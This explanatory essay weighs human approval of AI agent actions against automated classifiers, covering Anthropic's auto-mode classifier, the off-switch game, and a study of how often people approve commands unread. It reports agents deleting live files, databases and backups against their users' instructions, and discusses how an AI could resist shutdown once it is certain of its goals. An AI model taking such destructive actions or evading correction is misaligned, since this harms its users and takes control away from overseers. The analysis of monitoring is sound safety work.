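# Whether human review of AI actions differs in kind from automated execution

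## What a human check could add to a machine's action

Human review of AI actions lets a person approve, change or stop what an AI system does, before or after the action takes effect. Legislators, armed forces and software companies rely on it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, cite a count of more than forty government policies in the United States that require a person to be involved in algorithmic decisions. The practice now also covers AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser.

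People disagree about whether human review of a machine's action adds judgement that no machine step could supply or only delays the same outcome.

### One deletion by three routes

In 2026 a developer gave a coding agent eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data and told it to work on copies and leave the live files alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that ten jobs went smoothly. The eleventh involved deleting an old test copy that contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk, in this case the developer's live files. The cleanup followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with about 7,300 files that were meant to be deleted. The story rests on one Reddit post that has since disappeared, so some details may be wrong, but the mechanism is plausible and makes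 a good test case.

If nothing intervenes before an agent's delete command runs, the files are gone.

On the second route, the command first has to pass an automated check, a program or model that approves or blocks another system's action without asking a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check that the company offers in its coding agent, Claude Code. A second model (the classifier) receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, and either allows or blocks each command. Such a check might stop the deletion because it is large and irreversible. It might also allow the deletion, since the user asked for work on the test copy, and the fact that the folders are pointers would probably appear only in tool output, which the classifier doesn't receive.

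The third route is an approval prompt, a request the agent shows a person before carrying out one action. What it adds depends on the developer. He may judge the command better than the classifier would, or remember that the test copy contains many pointers to live files, which nothing on the screen shows. If he is away, the files survive until he returns. If he approves the deletion, he has authorised it and will find it harder to blame anyone else.

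A person on this third route is *in the loop*, meaning that nothing happens until they approve. A person *on the loop* watches while the machine acts and can stop it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an incident in which the developer, Sebastien Guillemot, was on the loop. He stopped the process, but too late to save the directory. Watching helps little at machine speed, when each step begins before a person can examine the previous one. In April 2026, for example, an agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds with a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

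Keeping a human in the loop also requires something other than the agent to block the action until the human approves it. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by Replit wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives, although its user had told it not to proceed without human approval. No mechanism made the agent wait for that approval.

### Four possible contributions

Human review differs in kind from automated execution if it does something that no faster or more accurate automated check could do in its place. One way to apply this is to imagine the automated check improving indefinitely, and to see whether the person still has something to contribute. The developer at the approval prompt could contribute four things: a better verdict on the evidence shown, knowledge that the system lacks, a delay, and authority or responsibility. (Crootof and colleagues list nine roles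 for a person in a loop, including the preservation of human jobs. Those that bear on whether a single action goes ahead, and on whose say-so, mostly fit under these four.)

A developer's decision to approve or block an action can be scored on the same scale as a program's, because a program could receive as input whatever the approval prompt shows the developer. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions that a check lets through, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless ones that it blocks. In the first published tests, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. A careful engineer may well miss fewer, but that would be a difference of degree, and a better classifier could close the gap.

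People are also worse at reviewing a machine's actions than one might expect. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions drivers who followed their GPS into rivers. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that comes from approving many similar requests. A developer who has clicked "approve" sixty times in a morning reads the next command less closely. Anthropic gives approval fatigue as a reason for building the classifier.

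A mediocre human check can still be worth having if its errors are independent of the machine's. Two checks have *independent errors* when a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses too. If each misses 20% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, the pair misses 4%, but if they miss the same actions, the pair still misses 20%. When a model has a fresh copy of itself review its script, as Guillemot's agent did, the two probably miss nearly the same actions. People and classifiers may also tend to miss the same actions. In the experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, compared with about 16 expected if their errors were independent. Two different programs can also have independent errors, so this is a reason to add a second check but only sometimes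 a reason to make it a person.

Knowledge that the system lacks is harder to dismiss. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, built a statistical test for it. Let $X$ be the data that a program can read, $Y$ the outcome and $\hat{Y}$ the expert's prediction. If the expert draws on nothing useful beyond $X$, then once $X$ is fixed the prediction carries no further information about the outcome:

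$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

One way to test whether an expert adds information missing from the recorded data is to pair cases whose recorded data are identical or nearly so, swap the expert's two decisions within each pair, and check whether the decisions then fit the outcomes better or worse. If the expert only adds noise, swaps should improve the fit about as often as they worsen it.

They tried this on 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, whom doctors had either admitted or sent home. $X$ was the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair made the result worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. So the doctors were using information outside the nine inputs. Some of it may have been whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score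 leaves out but a doctor can ask about.

The doctors were nevertheless less accurate overall than a simple rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1. Their decisions were right 55% of the time, compared with 60% for the rule. The rule also caught 98% of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome, almost as many as the 99% the doctors caught. A person can therefore have information that no algorithm could extract from the available data and still be less accurate than a simple algorithm, so comparing accuracy cannot settle whether a reviewer adds anything.

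What a reviewer knows makes human review different in kind only as long as nobody can record it. The doctors' knowledge is different in kind relative to those nine inputs, because no program restricted to them could replace it, but a program with a tenth input might. Similarly, an automated check that resolves where each folder points before a deletion has the same information as the developer who remembers the junctions, and has it every time.

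Of the things a human check can add, delay least requires a person, because a timer can also provide it. Crootof and colleagues describe a "friction" role, in which people are included because they are slow, and suggest that regulators could slow high-frequency trading by requiring human approval of individual trades. Often, though, it matters more that someone can undo the action afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a University of Chicago professor, William Baude, who asked an agent to update page numbers in old lecture notes and returned from lunch to find a year of notes and his current syllabus gone. No one had reviewed the deletion, but the files were recovered from Dropbox. A rule that deleted files stay recoverable for a month would provide most of the benefit of a slow reviewer here, without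 depending on anyone's availability.

The remaining thing a human check could add is authority, because approving an action can authorise it as well as assess it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code repository. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger correctly but erred on whether the user's words covered the action. A better classifier would predict consent more accurately, but a correct prediction that someone would consent is still not their consent, just as a bank that correctly predicts a customer would sign for a loan does not yet have a signature.

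This seems to me a writer's intuition worth testing.

At most, some reviewers can add permission to a machine's action, because the permission that counts is that of the principal, the person or body on whose behalf the system acts. A contractor who clicks through a queue of other people's approval prompts has no more authority than a classifier to which the principal has delegated the same job. The principal can also give permission in advance ("delete anything in this folder"), in which case the human contribution is setting the rule, and a reviewer has nothing to add at each prompt.

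Responsibility has a similar weakness. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person may legitimately answer for a decision if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Without those, the person takes the blame for a system they could not control, a position the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

A human check can be very useful without passing the test for a difference in kind. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud, and an audit that Crootof and colleagues cite found that 93% of its fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but if review accounted for even part of the gap, it spared many people a false accusation. A more accurate program would have spared them too.

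### The two positions

Human review could add judgement because a check needs a standard, and for many tasks nobody has written one down. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, a medical risk calculator may be built on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, while the physician knows that this patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out that users bring their context, preferences and expertise to oversight, and that people's criteria shift during the work. If users decide what they want only when they see the proposed action, there was no earlier preference for a classifier to learn. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) reserves human oversight for cases that need human authority, contextual judgement or clarification of intent. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*,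 adds that people want decisions that carry authority and that they can justify to one another, which accuracy alone does not provide.

On the opposing view, human review performs the same function as automated execution, only more slowly. A reviewer receives a description of an action and returns yes or no. A classifier does the same, sooner and without getting tired, and asking the person becomes less useful as predictions of the answer improve. Where the answer is nearly always yes, review only delays the machine's choice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that an agent whose approvals are pro forma has more autonomy in practice than the policy gives it. Clyde, who supplies material for both sides, also argues that if there were enough workers to review every decision faithfully, they could make the decisions themselves and the automation would have no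 purpose. This argument goes too far, since checking is often much less work than doing. For example, reading a list of files takes less time than working out which ones to delete.

The main question is what a human reviewer would still add if an automated check had access to everything that can be recorded about the reviewer's knowledge and preferences. The reviewer's verdicts and the delay they cause would probably add nothing. The reviewer's authority would still add something, although perhaps much less often than once per command. Whether the reviewer's knowledge would add anything depends on the setting.

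### Three questions for any human check

The same three questions apply to a developer at a command line, a judge with a risk score and an officer in front of a missile warning screen.

1. Did the human check change outcomes?
2. Could an automated check have changed them as well, and faster?
3. What would be left for the person to do once that check was in place?

Evidence on the first question starts with *overrides*, human decisions that depart from what the machine recommended or did. A low override rate is ambiguous, because the machine may be right most of the time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. If the machine is known to err and the operator never overrides it, the operator is not reviewing. The paper also proposes planting faults to see how many the reviewer catches. Good field data are scarce. *Human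 oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on the subject is conceptual or relies on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

Answering the second question requires comparing the human and automated checks on the same actions, including their miss rates, their false alarm rates and the information available to each. If the person had information that the program lacked, a fair comparison also depends on considering whether someone could have supplied it to the program.

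The answer to the third question determines what to build. If a human check still adds only delay, a timer or a recoverable delete will do. If it adds knowledge, the system can ask the person for the missing fact, which is a smaller request than approving the whole action. If it adds authority, the request has to reach the principal, and such requests have to be rare enough that the principal still reads them.

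## Predicting the reviewer's verdict instead of asking for it

An automated check that modelled a reviewer well enough could predict the reviewer's verdict without asking. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed building machines that choose every action this way. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a person called Hugh and a machine called Arthur. Without consulting Hugh, Arthur estimates the rating he would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

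The simplest version assumes a system that can assign probabilities to sentences in ordinary language. For each action, the program has this system estimate the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give it if he understood the situation and had a few hours to judge how good the action was. Such a system was hypothetical in 2014, but today's language models accept such questions. Anthropic's classifier does something narrower when it estimates whether a user's words cover a command.

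If the predictions are always right, the same actions go ahead whether or not Arthur stops to ask, and a real approval prompt changes only their timing. Hugh's values still shape everything Arthur does, but his presence adds nothing. This is the clearest case for the view that human review and automated execution are the same in kind.

Asking Hugh might even give a worse answer than predicting his verdict. Arthur predicts what Hugh would say after hours of thought, perhaps with assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight, whereas the real Hugh may be on his sixtieth prompt of the morning. But nobody observes that considered verdict. The model can only train on verdicts people actually gave, and if it learns from careless approvals, it will predict careless approvals. Christiano expects that if Hugh rated actions apathetically, Arthur would merely behave lackadaisically, which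 he considers a graceful failure compared with pursuing the wrong goal, but that seems too optimistic for an agent that can delete files.

Predicting a yes or a no is also not enough. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It puts the chance of collapse at 1% and expects Hugh to know for certain whether the bridge is sound. If Hugh would rate the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. Christiano proposes that ratings reflect the stakes, so that driving onto a bridge that falls gets a very bad rating. A check that blocks a command only when the user would probably object has the same flaw, since it would allow a deletion with a 1% chance of destroying a year's work.

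If Hugh is within reach, though, Arthur could do better than either crossing or staying put, by asking him.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out in *The Off-Switch Game* when a machine does better by asking permission. They mainly wanted to know whether a robot would leave its own off switch working, but in their model, switching the robot off is the same move as refusing it permission.

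The robot is considering one action. Let $U$ be the action's *utility*, a number for how much better or worse it leaves the human than doing nothing, which counts as 0. The robot's aim is to make the human as well off as possible, but it has only a probability distribution over $U$. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth $E[U]$ on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
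- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth $U$, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

A rational human, in the model's sense, knows $U$ and lets the action through exactly when it is at least zero. Waiting therefore yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. That is never less than $U$ and never less than 0, so its average cannot fall below either of the alternatives:

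$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],0)$$

Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, even if the robot is very confident that the human will approve.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) discusses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice right away or ask her first. Rob estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking right away is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, and the bookings she would approve are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

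The extra 8 comes entirely from the link between Alice's answer and what the hotel is worth to her. If she answered at random, asking would give a weighted average of 10 and 0, which can't exceed 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It's fairly clear what the car should do, and the toddler's verdict is unreliable, so the car shouldn't give the child an off switch.

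Even a small error rate can make asking a bad idea. Neth changes the range of possible values for the hotel to between −10 and 90, so that Alice probably wants it. Booking at once is now worth 40, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer misrepresents her preference more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. This is because asking gains at most 0.5, by preventing the occasional bad booking, while each wrong "no" loses a booking worth 45 on average.

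### What one review is worth

Review is free in the off-switch game, whereas a real approval prompt takes up someone's time and holds up the work. Let $c$ be the cost of that delay and attention, and let $p(U)$ be the chance that the reviewer lets through an action worth $U$ to the principal. With review, the principal gets $U$ with probability $p(U)$ and 0 otherwise, and pays $c$ either way. Without review, the best fixed policy is either always to act or never to act, whichever is better on average. The value of review is the difference:

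$$V = E[p(U)\,U] - c - \max(E[U],0)$$

Apart from $c$, this is the quantity that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use for the robot's incentive to wait. When acting is better than not acting on average, it rearranges to something easier to read:

$$V = E[(1-p(U))(-U)] - c$$

Here a blocked harmful action counts in favour of review and a blocked useful one counts against it.

The numbers in the following example are invented. An agent proposes to delete a folder that looks obsolete. In 95% of such cases the deletion is harmless and saves the principal 10 minutes. In the other 5% it destroys something the principal needs, at a cost of 100 minutes. Acting without review is worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 minutes on average. If the reviewer has miss rate $m$ and false alarm rate $f$, the value of review in minutes is

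$$V = 5(1-m) - 9.5f - c$$

| Reviewer | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Cost in minutes | Value of review in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect and free | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5.00 |
| Careful | 20% | 2% | 1 | 2.81 |
| Worn out | 80% | 2% | 1 | −0.19 |
| Careful but slow to reply | 20% | 2% | 5 | −1.19 |

If the careful reviewer's other figures stay the same, review is no longer worthwhile once the miss rate exceeds about 76% or a review takes more than about 3.8 minutes.

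Higher stakes don't always favour review. If the harmful deletion costs less than about 30 minutes, the agent should go ahead without asking the careful reviewer. If it costs more than about 830 minutes, nobody should allow such deletions at all, because a reviewer who misses one harmful deletion in five lets through too much damage. Review pays in between, and pays most at 190 minutes, where acting and not acting are equally good on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern when the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve: the incentive to ask shrinks as the action's expected worth moves away from zero in either direction. (A real reviewer would probably look harder at a more dangerous request, which would widen the range.)

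If a classifier screens deletions before the careful reviewer sees them, stops 80% of the harmful ones, never blocks a harmless one, and errs independently of the reviewer, then only about 1% of the deletions that reach the reviewer are harmful. On average, each review still takes a minute and loses another 0.2 minutes to false alarms, but it now prevents only 0.83 minutes of damage. The net value of a review falls from 2.81 minutes to about −0.4, even though the reviewer is as good as before.

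The formula is the same whether the reviewer is a person or a program. A program with the same $p(U)$ and a smaller $c$ is always worth more than a person, and when the machine has no uncertainty about $U$, even a perfect reviewer is worth $-c$. So if human review differs in kind, either people can reach a $p(U)$ that no program could, or they contribute something the formula leaves out.

### Who has the missing information

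In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the human sees everything relevant. They prove that if the person's observations add nothing to the machine's, there is a best joint strategy in which the machine never asks the person. This condition has the same form as the one Alur and colleagues tested on the emergency doctors. If the machine's observations add nothing to the person's, the machine can always ask without loss. These results assume that review takes no time or effort, and dropping that assumption would only strengthen the case for not asking.

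When each side has something the other lacks, a request for permission can be a clumsy way to combine the two. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a person wants an agent to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

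| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The pair do better if the agent runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, which averages 1.75. But if the person tells the agent which version is running, the agent can run the code only when it fits that version, for an average of 2. The person contributes one fact here, which a program could normally look up itself.

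A person can also approve something harmful because only the machine has detected the danger. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which an agent repeatedly chooses between acting and asking. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is retrieving a load when its sensors show that a shelf bracket is giving way. The operator can't see the sensor data. She thinks that 30% of such retrievals are hazardous and lose her 840, and that the rest gain her 430. She therefore expects an average gain of 49 and would approve the retrieval if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot goes ahead without asking and the load falls.

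The failure disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, because the request then works as a warning. In Tong's example, this gains 96 on average over never asking, even though the robot assigns only a 50% probability to the operator having priorities that would make her stop it. An agent that asks before every command loses this benefit because the person learns nothing from its requests.

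### When the person has no view yet

A prediction can only be as definite as the thing it predicts. Someone who asks an agent to shorten a report may not have decided whether to cut the history or the methods section. After a few hours' thought, she might choose either and stand by it. A predictor that gives each a 50% chance is then correct, and improving it won't make its prediction more definite. Asking her would settle the question, because she would decide by answering.

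Christiano's proposal deals with part of this, because Arthur predicts a considered view that Hugh needn't already hold. But Christiano recognises that very long reflection might change what a person cares about, so he prefers a prediction of what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. He also describes training a model on his own choices between two methods and letting it decide whether to choose or ask him for another example. Such a machine would ask mostly where people's views were open or hard to learn, which is far less often than at every step.

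If the person would be equally content with either result, the machine can also just pick one. The objection has force where she would come to care which one it picked, for instance because she must defend the report to others. Even asking her is imperfect then, because the proposal may influence her preference. If a prompt offers to cut the history and shows an "approve" button, she may well approve the cut because of how it was presented. Neth raises this possibility for Rob and Alice, and notes the worry that an AI system could have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy.

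### When the machine stops being uncertain

The robot in the off-switch game asks because it is uncertain, and a machine that learns from people becomes less uncertain over time. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the Arbital article as a response by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's research group at Berkeley.

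The article imagines an AI that gives equal probability to three possible goals, one of which is what its programmers really want. It starts to pursue the first, sees the programmers approach the off switch, and concludes that the first was wrong. Shutting down may then look better than hedging between the other two, since the programmers will pursue the right one. But the AI could instead avoid the shutdown, observe people until it has learned which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer, and an AI that foresees this may resist being switched off before then.

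The disappearance of uncertainty sounds less alarming in a coding agent, because a good predictor is meant to remove it. If the agent has learned the right thing, the prompts it skips would only have taken time. The danger is an agent that is equally certain but wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an error in the reward function such a system starts with can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown instruction. The system may correctly calculate from a mistaken $U$ that review has no value.

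Other work narrows the original result further. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that the original game lasts only one round, so the robot loses no later opportunities by being switched off.

One reply is that the machine's own estimate should not determine when it asks. In Carey's simplest example, hard-coding the system to obey the shutdown instruction restores a good outcome, but this fails if the system can bypass the point where the instruction could reach it. Christiano similarly suggests that, when the stakes are high, Arthur should sometimes have to consult the real Hugh even when it can correctly predict his answer, so that it also consults him when it wrongly believes it can.

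This gives the person a job that a better predictor can't take over. Checking whether the program's verdicts match Hugh's requires some verdicts from Hugh, because the program's own output can't serve as evidence. A sample would be enough, however, and Hugh could give his verdict afterwards when an action is easy to undo. Even the sample may be unnecessary if the program might instead be checked against outcomes, such as whether anyone later needed the deleted files.

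### When approval changes what the action is

In the off-switch game, an action is worth the same to the human whether the robot takes it without asking or after the human approves it. The model therefore represents approval only as information and omits its power to authorise the action.

The formula can accommodate this. Let $k$ be the amount by which an action is worse for the principal if nobody with the right to permit it has done so. Acting without asking is now worth $E[U]-k$, and the value of review becomes

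$$V = E[p(U)\,U] - c - \max(E[U]-k,0)$$

Suppose the machine knows $U$ exactly, $U$ is greater than $k$, and the reviewer is certain to approve. The information in the answer is worthless, but asking still has a value of $k - c$, so it is worthwhile if permission matters more than the interruption. For one more deletion in a scratch folder, $k$ is probably close to zero. It could be large for sending money or publishing something under the principal's name, and in some settings the law makes it large by requiring a person's decision.

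Someone who cares only about outcomes might reply that $k$ consists of ordinary harms, such as resentment, lost trust and legal liability. A program can estimate those harms, but its estimate shows only how much permission matters and doesn't grant it. A better reply is that $k$ is often zero for a particular prompt, because the principal has already given standing permission or the reviewer has no authority to give it. A prediction can sometimes stand in for consent, as when doctors treat an unconscious patient who can't wait according to what she would probably have wanted. It can do so because the doctors can't ask her, whereas an approval prompt exists only when it is possible to ask.

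### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher who wrote about computing, would probably have objected to comparing Hugh's verdict with Arthur's prediction of it at all. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains his argument in her tribute *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, which draws on his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Smith calls what AI systems do well *reckoning*, meaning skill at calculation. *Judgement* is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and it has to suit the situation. "Dispassionate" here means fair and open-minded, not indifferent, because Smith thinks judgement requires commitment to the world. A system that judges must be able to tell right from wrong about the things it represents, and the difference must matter to it. Smith wrote that most of the computational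 systems people build "don't give a damn".

The deletion that followed 614 junctions into a developer's live files shows what he may have had in mind. The label "old test copy" was accurate, but it didn't show what the deletion would reach. In Smith's terms, a person committed to the world answers to the files themselves and would want to know what the label actually covered. A program could have checked that too, but Smith's side could reply that somebody first had to realise pointers were a danger, and that there will always be another danger nobody has listed. Mitchell illustrates this with a children's book about a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

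It isn't clear how much this adds to the case for a difference in kind. If caring about the world leads a reviewer to better verdicts, the improvement shows up in $p(U)$, and a program can learn at least some of it from the verdicts of people who care. Arthur would then be reckoning about Hugh's judgement, and would do worst in situations unlike any that Hugh had ruled on. If caring doesn't change the verdicts, it doesn't change the outcomes either, though it may affect whom people trust or hold responsible. Mitchell believes that Smith's claim about what AI lacks still holds, but the argument includes no test that would distinguish a reviewer who cares from a program that reliably gives the same answers.

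Smith calls judgement the standard to which human thinking should aspire, which implies that people often fall short of it too. A developer who approves a command after glancing at its first few words hasn't deliberated or taken responsibility for what the command will do. By Smith's definition that approval isn't judgement, and as reckoning it is probably worse than the classifier's. His distinction is therefore between two ways of reviewing, and a person can do either. To judge in his sense, a reviewer would need at least time to deliberate, a way to see more than the description on the screen, and some stake in the result.

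Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning systems in situations that call for judgement, and that people impressed by reckoning would come to expect only reckoning from one another. An employer who measures reviewers by how many prompts they clear in an hour already expects only reckoning from them.

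## Approving a coding agent's commands one at a time

Anthropic has published tests in which people and a classifier judged the same commands, allowing a direct comparison between human reviewers and the program that replaces them in Claude Code. When the company introduced the classifier as "auto mode" in March 2026, Claude Code still asked a person to approve every file write and shell command by default, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. (A shell command is a text instruction to the operating system, such as one to delete a folder.) In August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

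### From approval prompt to classifier

In what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The developer can approve, refuse, or tell Claude Code not to ask about such commands again. Developers can also write *allow rules*, which let any command matching a pattern run without a prompt. A rule that covers one project's tests is fairly safe, but one that covers every command starting with "python" permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

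Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that let matching commands run without approval, often a broad one, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. So even before auto mode became the default, many commands probably ran without anyone reading them.

Auto mode handles each action in a fixed order, which Anthropic's *permission modes* sets out:

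1. The user's own rules come first. A deny rule blocks the action, an allow rule lets it through and an ask rule brings up a prompt. Claude Code sets aside very broad allow rules while auto mode is on, since they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
2. Actions that only read information mostly go ahead, as do most edits to files inside the project folder, which the developer can inspect afterwards.
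3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and requests to the network.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives only a yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags a command, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Adding the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate on real cases of overreach from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% therefore partly reflects a choice about how often to interrupt, since Anthropic could have had far fewer misses by accepting about twenty times as many false alarms.

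Besides the user's messages and the agent's commands, the classifier now sees a file of standing instructions called CLAUDE.md. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also withholds the output of tools, because that is where *prompt injection* comes from: hidden instructions, in a web page for example, meant to take over an agent. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on the cases of overreach. When Anthropic supplied only the commands, without the user's messages, the classifier missed the least of any version but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, apparently because it is much harder to tell from commands alone what a user has permitted than what is dangerous.

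Anthropic has since given the classifier facts that a careful developer might have looked up. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier, so this check is no longer a reason to ask the developer. Before code leaves the machine, the classifier now receives information about whether the destination is public or private. Some of these changes followed a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After the changes, the classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

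When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. If the person then approves the action, auto mode resumes. In an unattended run, the blocked action doesn't happen.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March article, and 97% according to its August one. Anthropic takes the later figure as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

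A low override rate alone isn't enough to distinguish between those explanations. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, approves an even larger share of requests, about 99%, and fatigue can't be the reason. The same Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, which is somewhat more informative, although a plan gives them more to disagree with.

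Surveys provide better evidence that people approve commands without reading them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet or connected tools. The answers are self-reported and the sample doesn't represent developers generally, but people seem more likely to understate this habit than to invent it.

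Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%), and the association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also looked less closely at the requests they still received.

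Developers may approve a kind of command without reading it because they have come to trust the agent with it, or because of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. For this reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against assuming that repeated approval shows trust.

Approval prompts give users little information. In production tools, a typical prompt displays the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble between agents and files, and counts the user's review as a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall under both). Approving `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine but authorises whatever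 the script contains. If the agent wrote that script earlier in the session, Anthropic's classifier is supposed to evaluate its contents, so the classifier's decision may be based on more information than the user has.

Users may also refuse commands for reasons that have little to do with danger. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Some of the 3% of prompts that users reject are probably attempts to correct the agent's direction. A classifier that catches every dangerous command would still let an agent spend an hour building the wrong thing, though developers can notice that without approving each command.

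### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August article includes an experiment on how people answer approval prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command could not run, because only the text had changed.

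The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells of the table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
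| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so human review added about half a percentage point.

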